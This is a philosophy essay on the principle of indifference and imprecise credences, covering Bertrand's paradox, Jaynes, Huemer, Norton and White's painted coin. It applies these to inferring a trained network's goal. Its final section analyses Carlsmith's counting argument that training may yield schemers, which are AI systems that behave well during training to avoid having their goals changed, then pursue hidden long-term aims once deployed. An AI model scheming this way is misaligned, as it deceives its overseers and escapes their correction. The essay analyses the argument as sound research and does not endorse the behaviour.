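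Equal credences explain the choice, since 1/2 is more than 1/10, but so do many unequal ones. Someone with credences of 0.6 in black and 0.4 in white for the first urn, and 0.19 in black and 0.09 in each of the other nine colours for the second, is also less confident in every colour from the second urn than in either colour from the first. To get from "more possibilities, less confidence" to exact equality, Wilcox must also claim that nothing about a colour matters except that it is one of the possibilities. In support, he argues that shape and colour must be irrelevant because the judgement stays the same if the balls become cubes and black becomes red. He also argues that we should treat similar cases alike, and that the principle explains our judgements about them better than its rivals do.

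The thought experiment also requires us to imagine complete ignorance. People who picture two urns may be drawing on what they know about how people fill urns. For example, someone who lists ten colours has probably put several of them in the urn. Another uncomfortable consequence of the principle is that if the list had a thousand colours, we would need a credence of 0.999 that the ball is not black, with only the length of the list as evidence about the urn's contents.

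Wilcox limits his version of the principle to finite sets of possibilities with a uniquely correct partition, where the evidence is symmetrical and the person knows nothing about the chances. He offers no general account of what makes a partition uniquely correct, but thinks we can often recognise one anyway, as we recognise chairs without a definition of "chair". That seems fair for three doors, but it leaves the difficult cases to intuition.

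*Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (Williamson 2018) offers another kind of argument, defending the principle as a way to guard against the worst case. In a simple version, a person with credence *x* in one possibility and 1 − *x* in the other receives a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the first is true and *x*² if the second is. A credence of 0.7 risks a penalty of 0.49, while a credence of 1/2 gives a penalty of 0.25 either way, which is the lowest possible maximum. Unlike the two urns, this gives a reason for exact equality. But it persuades only people who care most about the worst case, and with three possibilities the same reasoning gives 1/3 each, so we still need to know which partition to use.

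### Two goals that fit the same rewards

In some situations, all these defenders of numerical credences would give "get the coin" and "go right" a credence of 1/2 each. Suppose engineers have saved two trained networks, and tests have shown that one pursues the coin and the other heads right. Someone has deleted the labels, and an observer loads one of the files without knowing which it is. There are two possibilities, and whatever the observer knows about one file holds for the other, so the evidence supports both possibilities equally rather than leaving their support incomparable.

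An observer who knows only a newly trained network's reward record is more like the visitor to the factory. The record gives no more reason to expect "get the coin" than "go right", and apparently no more than "reach the far wall". But reaching the far wall is one way of going right. If White is correct, the evidence cannot be balanced in both comparisons, and the record does not show which one to reject. The widening test suggests instead that the support is incomparable. If "get the coin" and "reach the far wall" had equal support, then "reach the far wall or stop just short of it" would have more support than "get the coin", and it is hard to see why it would. The principle does not give a credence of 1/2 in either case.

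The observer's knowledge of the learning method may also break the symmetry. Pressing "right" is always useful, which is some reason to expect a network that goes right. But the reward always arrives when the agent touches the coin, which is some reason to expect a network that pursues the coin. Having a reason on each side does not justify even odds, because one reason may be stronger, and the observer may have no way to compare their strength. Results from similar networks would allow a comparison. If 70 out of 100 went right when the engineers moved the coin, and the observer had no other relevant evidence, the observer's credence that the next would go right should be about 0.7.

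An agent unsure whether its designers wanted it to collect coins or cover distance would learn little from such results. It would learn more by considering why they included a coin and why they ended the level when the agent touched it.

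## The case for indifference over one privileged description

White's defence implies that the visitor to the factory has made a mistake, but doesn't identify it. Some defenders of the principle go further and hold that each problem has one right description of the possibilities, and that applying indifference to that description gives sound probabilities. To find the right description, E. T. Jaynes looked at what a problem leaves unstated, while Michael Huemer looks at which facts explain which others.

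### Jaynes's straws

The physicist Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, defended the answer 1/2 to Bertrand's question about chords, against 1/3 and 1/4. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, with each straw that crosses the circle marking a chord. He agreed with the critics that indifference between events is dangerous, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible. He proposed indifference between *problems* instead, which means that two people who face equivalent problems with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities.

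Bertrand did not state which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on any of these. He then looked for a density *f*, the probability per unit area that the chord's midpoint lies at a given point in a circle of radius *R*.

He began with rotation. Two observers who watch from different directions have the same information, so they must use the same density for the chord's midpoint. That density can therefore depend only on the midpoint's distance *r* from the centre. All three of Bertrand's methods meet this condition, so it doesn't determine the distribution of chord lengths.

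Next, Jaynes drew a smaller circle with the same centre. To someone who looks only at the smaller circle, the problem is the same as before, so the straws that cross it must be distributed in a scaled-down copy of the original pattern. Only densities of the form

*f*(*r*) = *q* *r*^(*q*−2) / (2π*R*^*q*)

meet this condition, where *q* is any positive number. They make the probability of a long chord (1/2)^*q*. The radius method has *q* = 1 and the midpoint method has *q* = 2, so both survive. The endpoint method does not. If the ends of the chords are spread evenly around the large circle, then about 48 per cent of the straws that also cross a circle half the size make a long chord in it, instead of a third.

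Finally, Jaynes moved the circle slightly. Many straws cross both the old circle and the new one, and observers of the two circles must give the same set of straws the same probability. They can do so only if *q* = 1. Under the midpoint method, straws rarely pass very near the centre of a circle. But the new circle's centre is off-centre in the old one, where the same method makes straws more common, so the two observers would disagree.

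The only density left is *f* = 1/(2π*Rr*). It grows without limit near the centre, but the area of a thin ring of fixed width is proportional to its radius *r*, which cancels the 1/*r* in the density. Rings of equal width therefore have equal probability, so the distance from the centre is uniformly distributed and the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

Jaynes tested the result with a colleague, Charles Tyler, by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction, though Jaynes remarked that results from other people would be more convincing. He did not think that ignorance makes events equally frequent, and the match is instead evidence about how people toss straws. He accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. But he argued that any distribution other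 than the predicted one would have to differ from one circle to the next, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to arrange that.

### The chords that line up

Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. The last step of Jaynes's argument relies on one straw making a chord in two circles at once, so that both chords lie on the same line. Bertrand asked about a random chord of a circle, without linking it to a chord in another circle.

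Suppose people in separate rooms each pick two random points on the rim of their own circle and join them. The probability of a long chord is 1/3 in every room, whatever the size, position or orientation of the circle. The procedure fails Jaynes's tests only if we also require the chords to come from lines that run across several circles. Alon Drory, quoted in the blog post *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), has argued for the stronger conclusion that all three of Bertrand's answers, and others, follow from the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position.

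Jaynes's answer for straws still holds despite this objection. But that answer depends on knowing that the chords come from straws, a detail Jaynes had treated as a harmless way to make the question concrete.

The method also fails for the wine and water problem, as Jaynes acknowledged. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unstated that no distribution could be indifferent to all of it. He called such problems overdetermined, and thought that which problems are well posed was an open mathematical question. The agent that must trade coins against distance has the same difficulty.

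Shackel also considers falling back on indifference over all the probability measures one could put on the chords. The set of measures has no natural measure of its own, so the paradox returns at that level and every level above it. In a later book, Shackel instead proposes restricting the principle, using a more general rule about rational belief to determine where it applies.

### Maximum entropy

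Jaynes also championed a broader rule that includes indifference as a special case. Entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon introduced into information theory, measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us. For a finite list of cases with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one case is certain and highest when all cases are equally probable. The maximum entropy principle requires us to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what we know. Jaynes thought any other choice would build in a bias that our information does not support.

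Like the principle of indifference, the maximum entropy rule gives equal probabilities when we know only the list of cases. But it can also use information that breaks the symmetry. Suppose a spinner lands on 1, 2 or 3, and we know only that its expected result is 2.5. Equal probabilities would give an expected result of 2, so they don't fit, and the principle of indifference provides no alternative. Many distributions do fit, including 1/2 each for 2 and 3. The one with the highest entropy assigns probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 to 1, 2 and 3.

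For continuous quantities, the rule of maximising entropy needs a privileged description as much as indifference does. If we maximise the entropy of the distribution over the side of a cube from the factory, we get a uniform distribution over sides and a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1 cm. If we maximise it over volume instead, that probability is 1/8.

Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, examine whether that principle can settle Bertrand's question about chords. They point out that Jaynes's paper on the straws never calculates an entropy, although its abstract mentions the principle. They doubt that anyone could find the distribution with the highest entropy, because the chords have no natural measure, which leaves infinitely many distributions to compare.

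Shackel and Rowbottom's main argument is that no single distribution over the chords has the greatest entropy. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be unbounded, and infinitely many distributions over the chords have unbounded entropy, so they tie. For the rule to give one answer, all of them would have to agree on the probability of a long chord, meaning one longer than the triangle's side. But if one of them makes that probability more than 1/2, we can swap the long chords with the others to get another that makes it less than 1/2, so they can agree only on 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for a chord shorter than half the side, and 1/2 for a chord between half the side and the whole side. These three cases exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2. Shackel and Rowbottom call this a revenge paradox.

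The swap ignores geometry, so a defender of the rule might admit only distributions that respect the symmetries of the circle. Shackel and Rowbottom reply that the rule was supposed to select the least biased of *all* the distributions, so excluding those with the most entropy defeats its purpose. Even if we exclude them, two of the uniform distributions behind Bertrand's original answers tie for the highest entropy. Adding Jaynes's requirements about straws would break the tie, but then symmetry rather than entropy would determine which distribution we choose.

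### Giving up labelling invariance

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, accept that uniform distributions conflict but deny that this harms the principle. They state the principle using the Haar measure, which gives a set the same size wherever the symmetries of its space move it. On a circle, for example, arcs of equal length get equal probability. They then ask whether these uniform probabilities have what they call labelling invariance, which roughly means that if we match the possibilities in one space one-to-one with those in another, matching events get the same uniform probability in both.

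Labelling invariance holds for a die. If we rename its faces after six colours, each still has probability 1/6, because renaming does not change the number of cases. It fails for a cube whose side is at most 2 cm, because indifference over side length gives probability 1/2 to a side of at most 1 cm, while indifference over volume gives the same event probability 1/8. Gyenis and Rédei interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that labelling invariance fails.

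Despite this failure, an event has the same probability under any name as long as we keep the same distribution. If the side length is uniform, the probability that the volume is at most 1 cm³ is 1/2, the same as the probability that the side is at most 1 cm. We get 1/8 only by switching to a distribution that is uniform over volume, and the principle does not require a uniform distribution to stay uniform after relabelling. On this reading, the principle contradicts itself only if we add labelling invariance to it.

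This reading makes the principle consistent but much less useful. A visitor to the factory who gives up labelling invariance still has to choose between sides and volumes. Gyenis and Rédei themselves hold that no version of the principle can guarantee that the classical approach, which relies on equally possible cases, will predict successfully. Shackel and Rowbottom add that Gyenis and Rédei state their general paradox for pairs of spaces that already have measures. They say this leaves unexplained how it relates to the chord problem, which arises because the set of chords has no measure to begin with.

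### Huemer's rule of explanatory priority

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes that when two descriptions compete, we should apply indifference to the one that is explanatorily more basic. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes. A fact is also more basic than any fact that holds in virtue of it.

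Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Indifference over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took at most an hour and a half. Indifference over the speed gives 2/3, because the trip was that short only if she averaged at least 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, the speed causes the trip to take as long as it does. He gives priority to the cause, so it doesn't matter that we define speed in terms of time. Two people who learned the concepts in a different order should still give the same answer.

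Huemer does not discuss the cube factory, but his rule is easy to apply to it if we know how the factory works. If a worker sets the side length on a dial and a machine cuts a cube to match, the side length explains the volume, and the probability that the side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If the factory instead pours varying amounts of iron, the volume explains the side length, and that probability is 1/8.

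A visitor may not know whether the factory sets the side or the volume of its cubes. In a finished cube, these are two measurements of one object, and neither causes the other. The visitor might give each kind of factory a probability of 1/2 and average the answers to get 5/16. But a third kind of factory might set the area of a face, and indifference over all three gives 7/24. The partition problem therefore recurs, because the answer depends on which kinds of factory the visitor counts. Even knowing that the factory pours iron may not settle which quantity to be indifferent over. The volume may depend on how long a valve stays open, and if the flow slows as the ladle empties, equal times do not pour equal volumes.

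A substance's density and specific volume are a harder case, because they are two ways to state one fact. Huemer concedes that in some cases neither description is prior, and suggests that the probability may then be indeterminate or that we may need some other principle. If the substance consists of one kind of atom in a regular pattern, the spacing between the atoms is a more basic quantity that explains both. Indifference over the spacing gives a probability of about 0.67 that the density is below 2, compared with 1/2 for indifference over density and 3/4 for indifference over specific volume. But someone who has never heard of atoms cannot apply the rule to their spacing. Huemer advises using the most basic level one knows about and revising one's starting probabilities on learning of a deeper one. This is workable, but the visitor's answer then depends on how much physics the visitor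 knows.

Huemer developed the rule mainly to defend learning from experience. Suppose an observer watches a series of training runs that each produce either an agent that gets the coin or one that goes right. If the observer starts with equal credence in every possible *sequence* of results, each result is independent of the others, and after 98 agents that go right, the observer's credence that the next one will go right is still 1/2. If the observer instead starts with a uniform distribution over the *chance* that a run produces an agent that goes right, that credence after *n* such agents in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 99/100 after 98. Huemer argues for the second starting point because chances explain sequences.

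Followers of Hume take laws and chances to be mere summaries of what happens. For them the particular events come first, so if they followed Huemer's rule, they would learn nothing. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject their view of laws.

Finding the basic level does not guarantee a single way to divide it up either. A uniform distribution over chances gives a probability of zero to a chance of exactly 1, so no number of observations could confirm that the outcome is certain. Huemer tries giving probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a law determines the outcome and 1/2 to the hypothesis that none does. But then a single result raises the credence that the next will be of the same kind to 83 per cent, which he finds scarcely believable.

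### Weights, functions and goals

At least three descriptions of a trained network could be treated as basic: its weights, the function they compute, and the goal we attribute to it. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and many functions correspond to the same goal, so indifference over one of these descriptions is not indifference over the others.

A toy network with two weights, each between 0 and 1, shows the difference. It multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second, so the product of the weights determines the function. Suppose the agent fetches the coin if the product is above 1/4 and otherwise runs past it, and that every setting earns full reward in training. Indifference over the two goals gives "get the coin" a probability of 1/2. Indifference over the functions, meaning over the product, gives it 3/4. Indifference over the weights gives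 it about 0.40, because two numbers between 0 and 1 tend to have a small product.

One of Huemer's examples suggests how his rule would order weights, functions and goals. Someone has made a conscious brain and put it in one of four million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. Huemer thinks the probability that the brain is in pain is 1/40, because it would be in pain in virtue of its physical state. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely would give 1/3 instead. A network likewise computes its function in virtue of its weights, and we attribute a goal to it in virtue of what that function does. The weights would therefore be the most basic, followed by the function and then the goal.

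However, the weights also have causes. Each training step depended on how well the current function scored, so earlier functions helped cause the final weights, even though those weights are prior to the final function. If the basic description is the one that comes first causally, it consists of the starting weights, the training levels and their order. An observer using that description may not need a principle of indifference, because the engineers chose the distribution from which they drew the starting weights.

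Jaynes's approach would look for changes that leave the problem the same. In the toy network, swapping the two weights does not change the function, so the probabilities should not depend on which weight comes first. Larger networks have many more such symmetries. But these symmetries do not determine a single distribution. In the toy network, a uniform distribution over the weights is unchanged by the swap, and so is a uniform distribution over their squares, which raises the probability of "get the coin" from about 0.40 to about 0.76.

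How the toy network got its weights would settle the matter. If the engineers drew each weight uniformly and kept the first pair that earned full reward, 0.40 would be the actual chance that the agent fetches the coin. But training changes weights in small steps, so the share of well-scoring weights that make the agent pursue a given goal is a good guide to the result only if training reaches each region of those weights about as often as random draws would.

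## The case against any definite credence under ignorance

Some philosophers conclude that no single probability is the right credence when an observer knows neither how engineers sampled a network's weights nor which description of the network is basic. John Norton proposes instead a single value for ignorance that is not a probability, while James Joyce and others propose a set of probabilities.

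### Norton's ignorance value

Norton regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude if it requires only equal belief, not equal probability, in possibilities we have no grounds to choose between. He assumes only that we can compare degrees of belief and that a claim never deserves less belief than another claim that implies it.

Suppose an observer is completely ignorant about which of three goals a network has, "get the coin", "keep moving right" or "reach the far wall", and gives each the same degree of belief, *I*. If the observer then merges the last two into "go right", ignorance requires equal belief in the two remaining cases as well. "Get the coin" still has the value *I*, so "go right" must also have the value *I*, even though it combines two cases that each have that value.

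Norton gives a second argument, in which the two descriptions match perfectly, because a critic could object that a list of three and a list of two differ enough to justify different treatment. A secret message concerns land and sea, and there are two code books. Each code number in book B stands for the negation of what it stands for in book A, so number 6 means "sea" in A and "not sea" in B. Someone who knows nothing about the message assumes that book A is in use, decides how strongly to believe the content of each number, and then learns that the book is B. Given their ignorance, their degree of belief for each number should stay the same, so "sea" and "not sea" deserve equal belief. By the same reasoning, so do "sea but not land" and its negation, "land or not sea".

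These equalities force all four claims to the same value. "Sea but not land" implies "sea", so it deserves no more belief than "sea", which deserves the same belief as "not sea". "Not sea" implies "land or not sea", so it deserves no more belief than "land or not sea", which deserves the same belief as "sea but not land". Belief never decreases along this chain, and the chain returns to its first claim, so belief cannot increase at any step.

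In complete ignorance, then, there are only three degrees of belief: a value for what must be true, a value for what cannot be true, and *I* for everything else. These degrees do not add like probabilities. If two coins are on display and we know nothing about how they got there, "exactly one head" has the value *I*, and so does each of the two ways it could happen. The wine and water paradox disappears because every range of ratios gets *I* under both descriptions.

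This consistency has drawbacks. A ticket that wins if the network goes right is at least as good as one that wins only if it reaches the far wall, and may win when the other loses. Norton assigns the two claims the same value, so the reason to prefer the first ticket has to come from logic alone. He also concedes that *I* is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating, and an observer who is about to test the network needs some rule for leaving the state of ignorance. Norton does not intend *I* for dice or labelled doors, where he thinks equal probabilities are appropriate because we know enough to identify the right partition.

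### Sets of probabilities

Joyce keeps probabilities but uses many at once. He calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage that Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes and then argues against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with an imaginary committee that represents one person's beliefs. Each member has a precise credence in every claim and obeys the laws of probability. If every member gives a claim a credence of 1/2, so does the person. If the members' credences run from 0.2 to 0.7, the person's credence is that range. When the person learns something, each member updates by the standard Bayesian rule. On the wide-interval view, someone completely ignorant about a claim should have a credence in it that ranges from 0 to 1.

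This distinguishes a lack of relevant evidence from evidence that supports a credence of 1/2. Suppose we know that one coin is fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while a second coin has never been tossed and has an unknown bias. Under indifference, the credence in heads is 1/2 for both coins. On Joyce's view, it is 1/2 for the first and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

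Defenders of precise credences reply that such credences can also represent the difference, through how they change with new evidence. If we start with a uniform distribution over the second coin's chance of heads, seeing it land heads once raises our credence that it will do so again from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas seeing the first coin land heads hardly changes our credence about its next toss. This seems a good answer to the objection that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it, but it does not explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin.

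The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a sharper example of that preference. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they are maximising expected value, the first preference implies that they consider red more probable than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no precise credences fit both. With imprecise credences, red has probability 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, so a person who dislikes unknown odds can have both preferences. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than people once thought, and its existence does not show that it is rational.

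Imprecise credences also handle redescription. The set of all probability distributions over the ratio of wine to water remains the set of all distributions when we invert the ratio, so a person can be equally noncommittal about both ratios. Unlike Norton's single value, a set of distributions also preserves the logical relation between "go right" and "reach the far wall". Both credences may range from 0 to 1, but no distribution in the set assigns the second a higher probability than the first.

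Norton objects to sets of probability functions because he expects complete ignorance to look the same when we swap every claim with its negation. If a function in the set gives 1/3 to each of three mutually exclusive colours, it gives 2/3 to each of their negations. After the swap, each colour would have 2/3, which no probability function allows because the total would exceed 1. A defender of sets can reasonably reply that the swap changes more than labels, since "red" and "blue" exclude each other while "not red" and "not blue" do not.

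A more practical problem is that a person who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 can never narrow it by ordinary evidence. Suppose a test result is nine times as likely if the network goes right as if it pursues the coin. A committee member with credence 0.1 in "go right" moves to 0.5, but one with 0.01 moves only to about 0.08, and members who start closer to zero end up lower still, with no limit above zero. The range after the test is still 0 to 1. If the range had been 0.1 to 0.9, the same result would have moved it to roughly 0.5 to 0.99. The statistician Peter Walley accepts that total ignorance is useless as a starting point and recommends ranges that are nearly as wide. Evidence can narrow these ranges, but someone has to choose whether they start at 0.1 or 0.05, and the imprecise view was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

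### White's painted coin

White devised the best-known objection to imprecise credences, which Topey retells in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Mark has no idea whether some claim *p* is true, but knows that Jack knows. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints it so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes "*p*" on one side and "not *p*" on the other, and explains that the true one is on the heads side. Then he tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "*p*" facing up.

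Mark now knows that *p* is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so he must have the same credence in *p* as in heads. Before the toss, his credence in heads was 1/2, while on the wide-interval view his credence in *p* ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one of them has to change.

Perhaps Mark's credence in *p* should sharpen to 1/2, but the toss of a fair coin seems to tell him nothing about *p*. His credence would also have sharpened to 1/2 if "not *p*" had landed facing up. He could have foreseen this, so it seems he should have had a credence of 1/2 from the start. This last step relies on van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which roughly requires a person's present credence to match the credence they expect to reach later by responding rationally to new information.

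The alternative is that Mark's credence in heads spreads out to cover the range from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and the committee model requires it. Take a member whose credence in *p* is *x*. The coin lands with "*p*" up if *p* is true and it lands heads, which has probability *x*/2, or if *p* is false and it lands tails, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. The total is 1/2, so after seeing "*p*" the member's credence in heads is

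(*x*/2) ÷ (1/2) = *x*.

A member with credence 0.9 in *p* now has credence 0.9 in heads, and one with 0.1 has 0.1. All the members had credence 1/2 in heads before the toss, but their credences now cover the whole range. If "not *p*" had landed up, a member with credence *x* in *p* would have credence 1 − *x* in heads, which also covers the whole range. Mark therefore knows that he will lose his definite credence in heads however the coin lands, and by Reflection he should give it up before the toss. That is absurd, since he knows the coin is fair and paint does not change its chances. White concludes that Mark's credence in *p* should have been 1/2 all along.

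Joyce accepts dilation but denies that Mark will be in the same state of belief whichever side lands up. The members who become confident of heads are those who were confident of *p* if the coin lands "*p*" up, and those who doubted *p* if it lands "not *p*" up. Joyce calls the two states complementary. Mark's credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1 in both, but that range leaves out how heads is connected to *p*. Each member satisfies Reflection, because each gives equal probability to ending up with a credence in heads of *x* or 1 − *x*, and these average to 1/2.

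The committee also shows why seeing "*p*" may be relevant to whether the coin landed heads. It proves heads to someone certain of *p* and tails to someone certain that *p* is false. This evidence is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in *p* is exactly 1/2. So if White assumes that seeing "*p*" gives Mark no evidence about heads, he is close to assuming the credence he wants to establish.

White's argument also seems to prove too much. Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose colour we know nothing about. If the argument requires only that we have no idea whether a claim is true, it applies equally to "the book is red", "the book is black" and "the book is blue". Each should then get a credence of 1/2, for a total of 3/2. White can answer that the evidence is not balanced between each colour and its negation, but then Mark's having no idea about *p* is not enough to make his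 credence 1/2 either.

Topey thinks Joyce's reply fails, because Reflection normally still applies when a person's other beliefs differ. In Topey's example, Mark has a credence of 0.3 that Amanda was at his party. Tomorrow a friend will tell him that Amanda and one other person, either Becky or Carl, were both there or both absent. Mark's credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5 in either case, though he will link her attendance to Becky's in one and Carl's in the other. It seems clear to Topey that Mark should move to 0.5 now.

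Topey also derives an awkward consequence from Joyce's reply. After "*p*" lands face up, Mark's attitude to heads is the same as his attitude to *p*, and after "not *p*" lands face up, it is the same as his attitude to not-*p*. If the two attitudes to heads differ, as Joyce holds, then Mark's attitudes to *p* and not-*p* differ too. If the toss taught him nothing about *p*, those attitudes must have differed before it, even though he was equally ignorant about both.

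A defender of Joyce could accept this. For every member with credence 0.9 in *p* there is another with 0.1, so exchanging *p* and not-*p* leaves the committee as a whole unchanged, and that may be all the symmetry that ignorance requires. How convincing this reply is depends on how literally we take the committee. Joyce says that people keep track only of judgements such as "X is more likely than Y", and that the set of probability functions formally represents those judgements. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, tries to solve both the conflict with Reflection and the failure to learn by constraining the set as a whole.

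### Choosing between actions

Imprecise credences are harder to act on than precise ones. In the earlier example, an agent finds the coin at the left-hand end of a level. It loses 10 points if it mistakenly goes right, 100 if it mistakenly goes left, and 1 if it asks. If *x* is its credence that its designers want the coin, the expected loss is 10*x* for going right and 100(1 − *x*) for going left. Going right is best if *x* is below 0.1, going left is best if *x* is above 0.99, and asking is best in between. If the agent's credence is imprecise and spans the whole range from 0 to 1, each action is best for some values of *x*, so expected value gives no single ranking of the three.

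A permissive rule allows any action that is best according to at least one member. Here it allows all three, including going left at the risk of 100 points. Elga objects to imprecise credences with a case in which such permissiveness looks irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 otherwise. The second, offered immediately afterwards, wins 15 on heads and loses 10 otherwise. For someone whose credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so the permissive rule allows them to decline each bet when it is offered, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

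Elga argued that no rule for imprecise credences could forbid declining both bets. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that some rules do, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. For example, if a person chooses a plan for both bets together, declining both is ruled out because every committee member prefers taking both to taking neither. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that the rule Elga's critics recommend gives implausible results in other problems. They would rather accept that declining both is sometimes permissible. They add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

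A cautious rule compares actions by their worst expected value over the committee. It requires the agent to ask, which seems sensible when the penalty for asking is 1 point. But it would still require asking if the penalty were 9.9 points, though going right would have a lower expected loss for every credence below 0.99. The rule can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose Mark can win 15 if Jack's painted coin lands heads and lose 10 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth 2.5 to him. Once he has seen which side is up, its worst expected value is −10 and he will decline it. If he foresees this, he should be willing to pay almost 2.5 to commit himself to the bet before he looks.

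The agent could avoid these results by picking one member of the committee and always following that member's advice. It would then behave exactly like an agent with a precise credence, even though the evidence did not determine that credence. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice, does not use credences.

### Whether bets reveal a credence

Some philosophers doubt that anyone who has to act can avoid precise credences. On a view that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a person's credence in a claim is the betting price they regard as fair. If a ticket pays 1 when *p* is true, someone equally willing to buy or sell it for 0.6 has a credence of 0.6 in *p*. A person with an imprecise credence might buy the ticket at any price up to 0.3, sell it at 0.7 or above, and do neither in between. Critics object that declining to bet is also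 a choice. If this person had to either buy or sell at every price, they would switch from buying to selling at some price, and that price would be their credence.

But a forced choice need not express a view the person already held. Joyce complains that behaviour alone cannot distinguish choices that reveal what a person wants from choices that do not. One way to detect a missing preference is to offer someone either 10 dollars if *p* is true or 10 dollars if it is false, and then add one cent to the first prize. A person with a credence of exactly 1/2 was indifferent before, so the extra cent should make them prefer the first bet. A person who had no way to compare the two bets may still be undecided, which would not happen with any precise credence.

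Refusing to bet is weaker evidence, since people with precise credences can also have good reason to refuse. *Shady Gambles* (2008), a blog post that sides with White, describes a bet that costs 10 dollars if a claim is false and pays 15 if it is true. Someone with a credence of 1/2 should apparently accept, yet it seems reasonable to decline when one knows nothing about the claim. The post suggests that we are reluctant because the person offering the bet may know more than we do. This explains many refusals, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the preferences about Ellsberg's urn in a similar way. The explanation does not help much with Mark's kind of ignorance when nobody is offering him a bet, because the question is then what his evidence supports, not which bets are safe.

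Even if every agent's choices revealed a precise credence, the principle of indifference would not follow. An engineer who buys and sells tickets on "go right" at 0.7 has a precise credence, just as one who trades them at 0.5 does, and the betting argument gives no reason to prefer 0.5.

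## The case for expecting unintended goals because they are more numerous

A counting argument concludes that an outcome will probably have some property because most of the possible outcomes have it. Most lottery tickets lose, for example, so any particular ticket will probably lose. Some AI safety researchers argue similarly that far more unintended goals than intended ones would earn full reward in training, so a trained system will probably have an unintended one.

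The best-known version of this argument concerns schemers, systems that behave well in training as a means to a different, longer-term goal. A schemer would be harder to detect than the agent in the coin game that heads right, because engineers can expose that agent by moving the coin. If a schemer wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future, and understood that it was in training, it would fetch the coin wherever the engineers put it, so that they would leave its goal unchanged and eventually deploy the system.

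### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Systems that earn full reward without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers can earn full reward with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers earn full reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

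In the coin game, a system that doesn't scheme can earn full reward by pursuing the coin, a proxy such as reaching the right-hand end, or the reward itself. All three goals are closely tied to what the engineers reward.

A schemer's goal can be almost anything, as long as it concerns what happens later. Carlsmith's examples are paperclips, staples and happiness, each over all time. But step 2 assumes that scheming works. The system has to understand that it is in training, and behaving well now has to be a good way to achieve its goal later. Carlsmith is not sure that the second condition would hold, because training might keep changing the system's goal despite the good behaviour, or the system might never gain enough power to make the wait worthwhile.

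The word "more" in step 3 also needs explaining, because there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Carlsmith uses "count" loosely to mean some measure of how large each set of goals is. He notes that a computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so we could literally count those. But counting settings might not favour schemers even if counting goals did.

Step 4 resembles the obviously bad argument that nobody will manage to build a working car because almost no arrangement of car parts is one. That argument fails because car makers are good at selecting the right arrangement. Carlsmith's argument is that schemers are the majority even among systems that earn full reward, so it already accounts for some of training's power to select.

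### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith calls the argument "strict" when it goes directly from the numbers to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer. He considers two ways to justify this step. One is to claim that training is equally likely to produce each individual system that earns full reward. This claim is about physical chance, so it needs evidence about training. The other is to accept that training may favour some systems, but give them all equal credence because we don't know which ones it favours. This applies the principle of indifference to a partition into individual systems.

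Carlsmith doubts that indifference should apply to individual systems. Suppose Bob went out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. Indifference over restaurants gives a probability of 10/12 that he ate Chinese food. But if Bob has a favourite cuisine and we don't know which, indifference over cuisines seems more reasonable, which gives 1/3. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Carlsmith divides the systems that earn full reward into four classes, three kinds of non-schemer and schemers. Indifference over the classes gives schemers a probability of 1/4, while indifference over individual systems might make a schemer almost certain.

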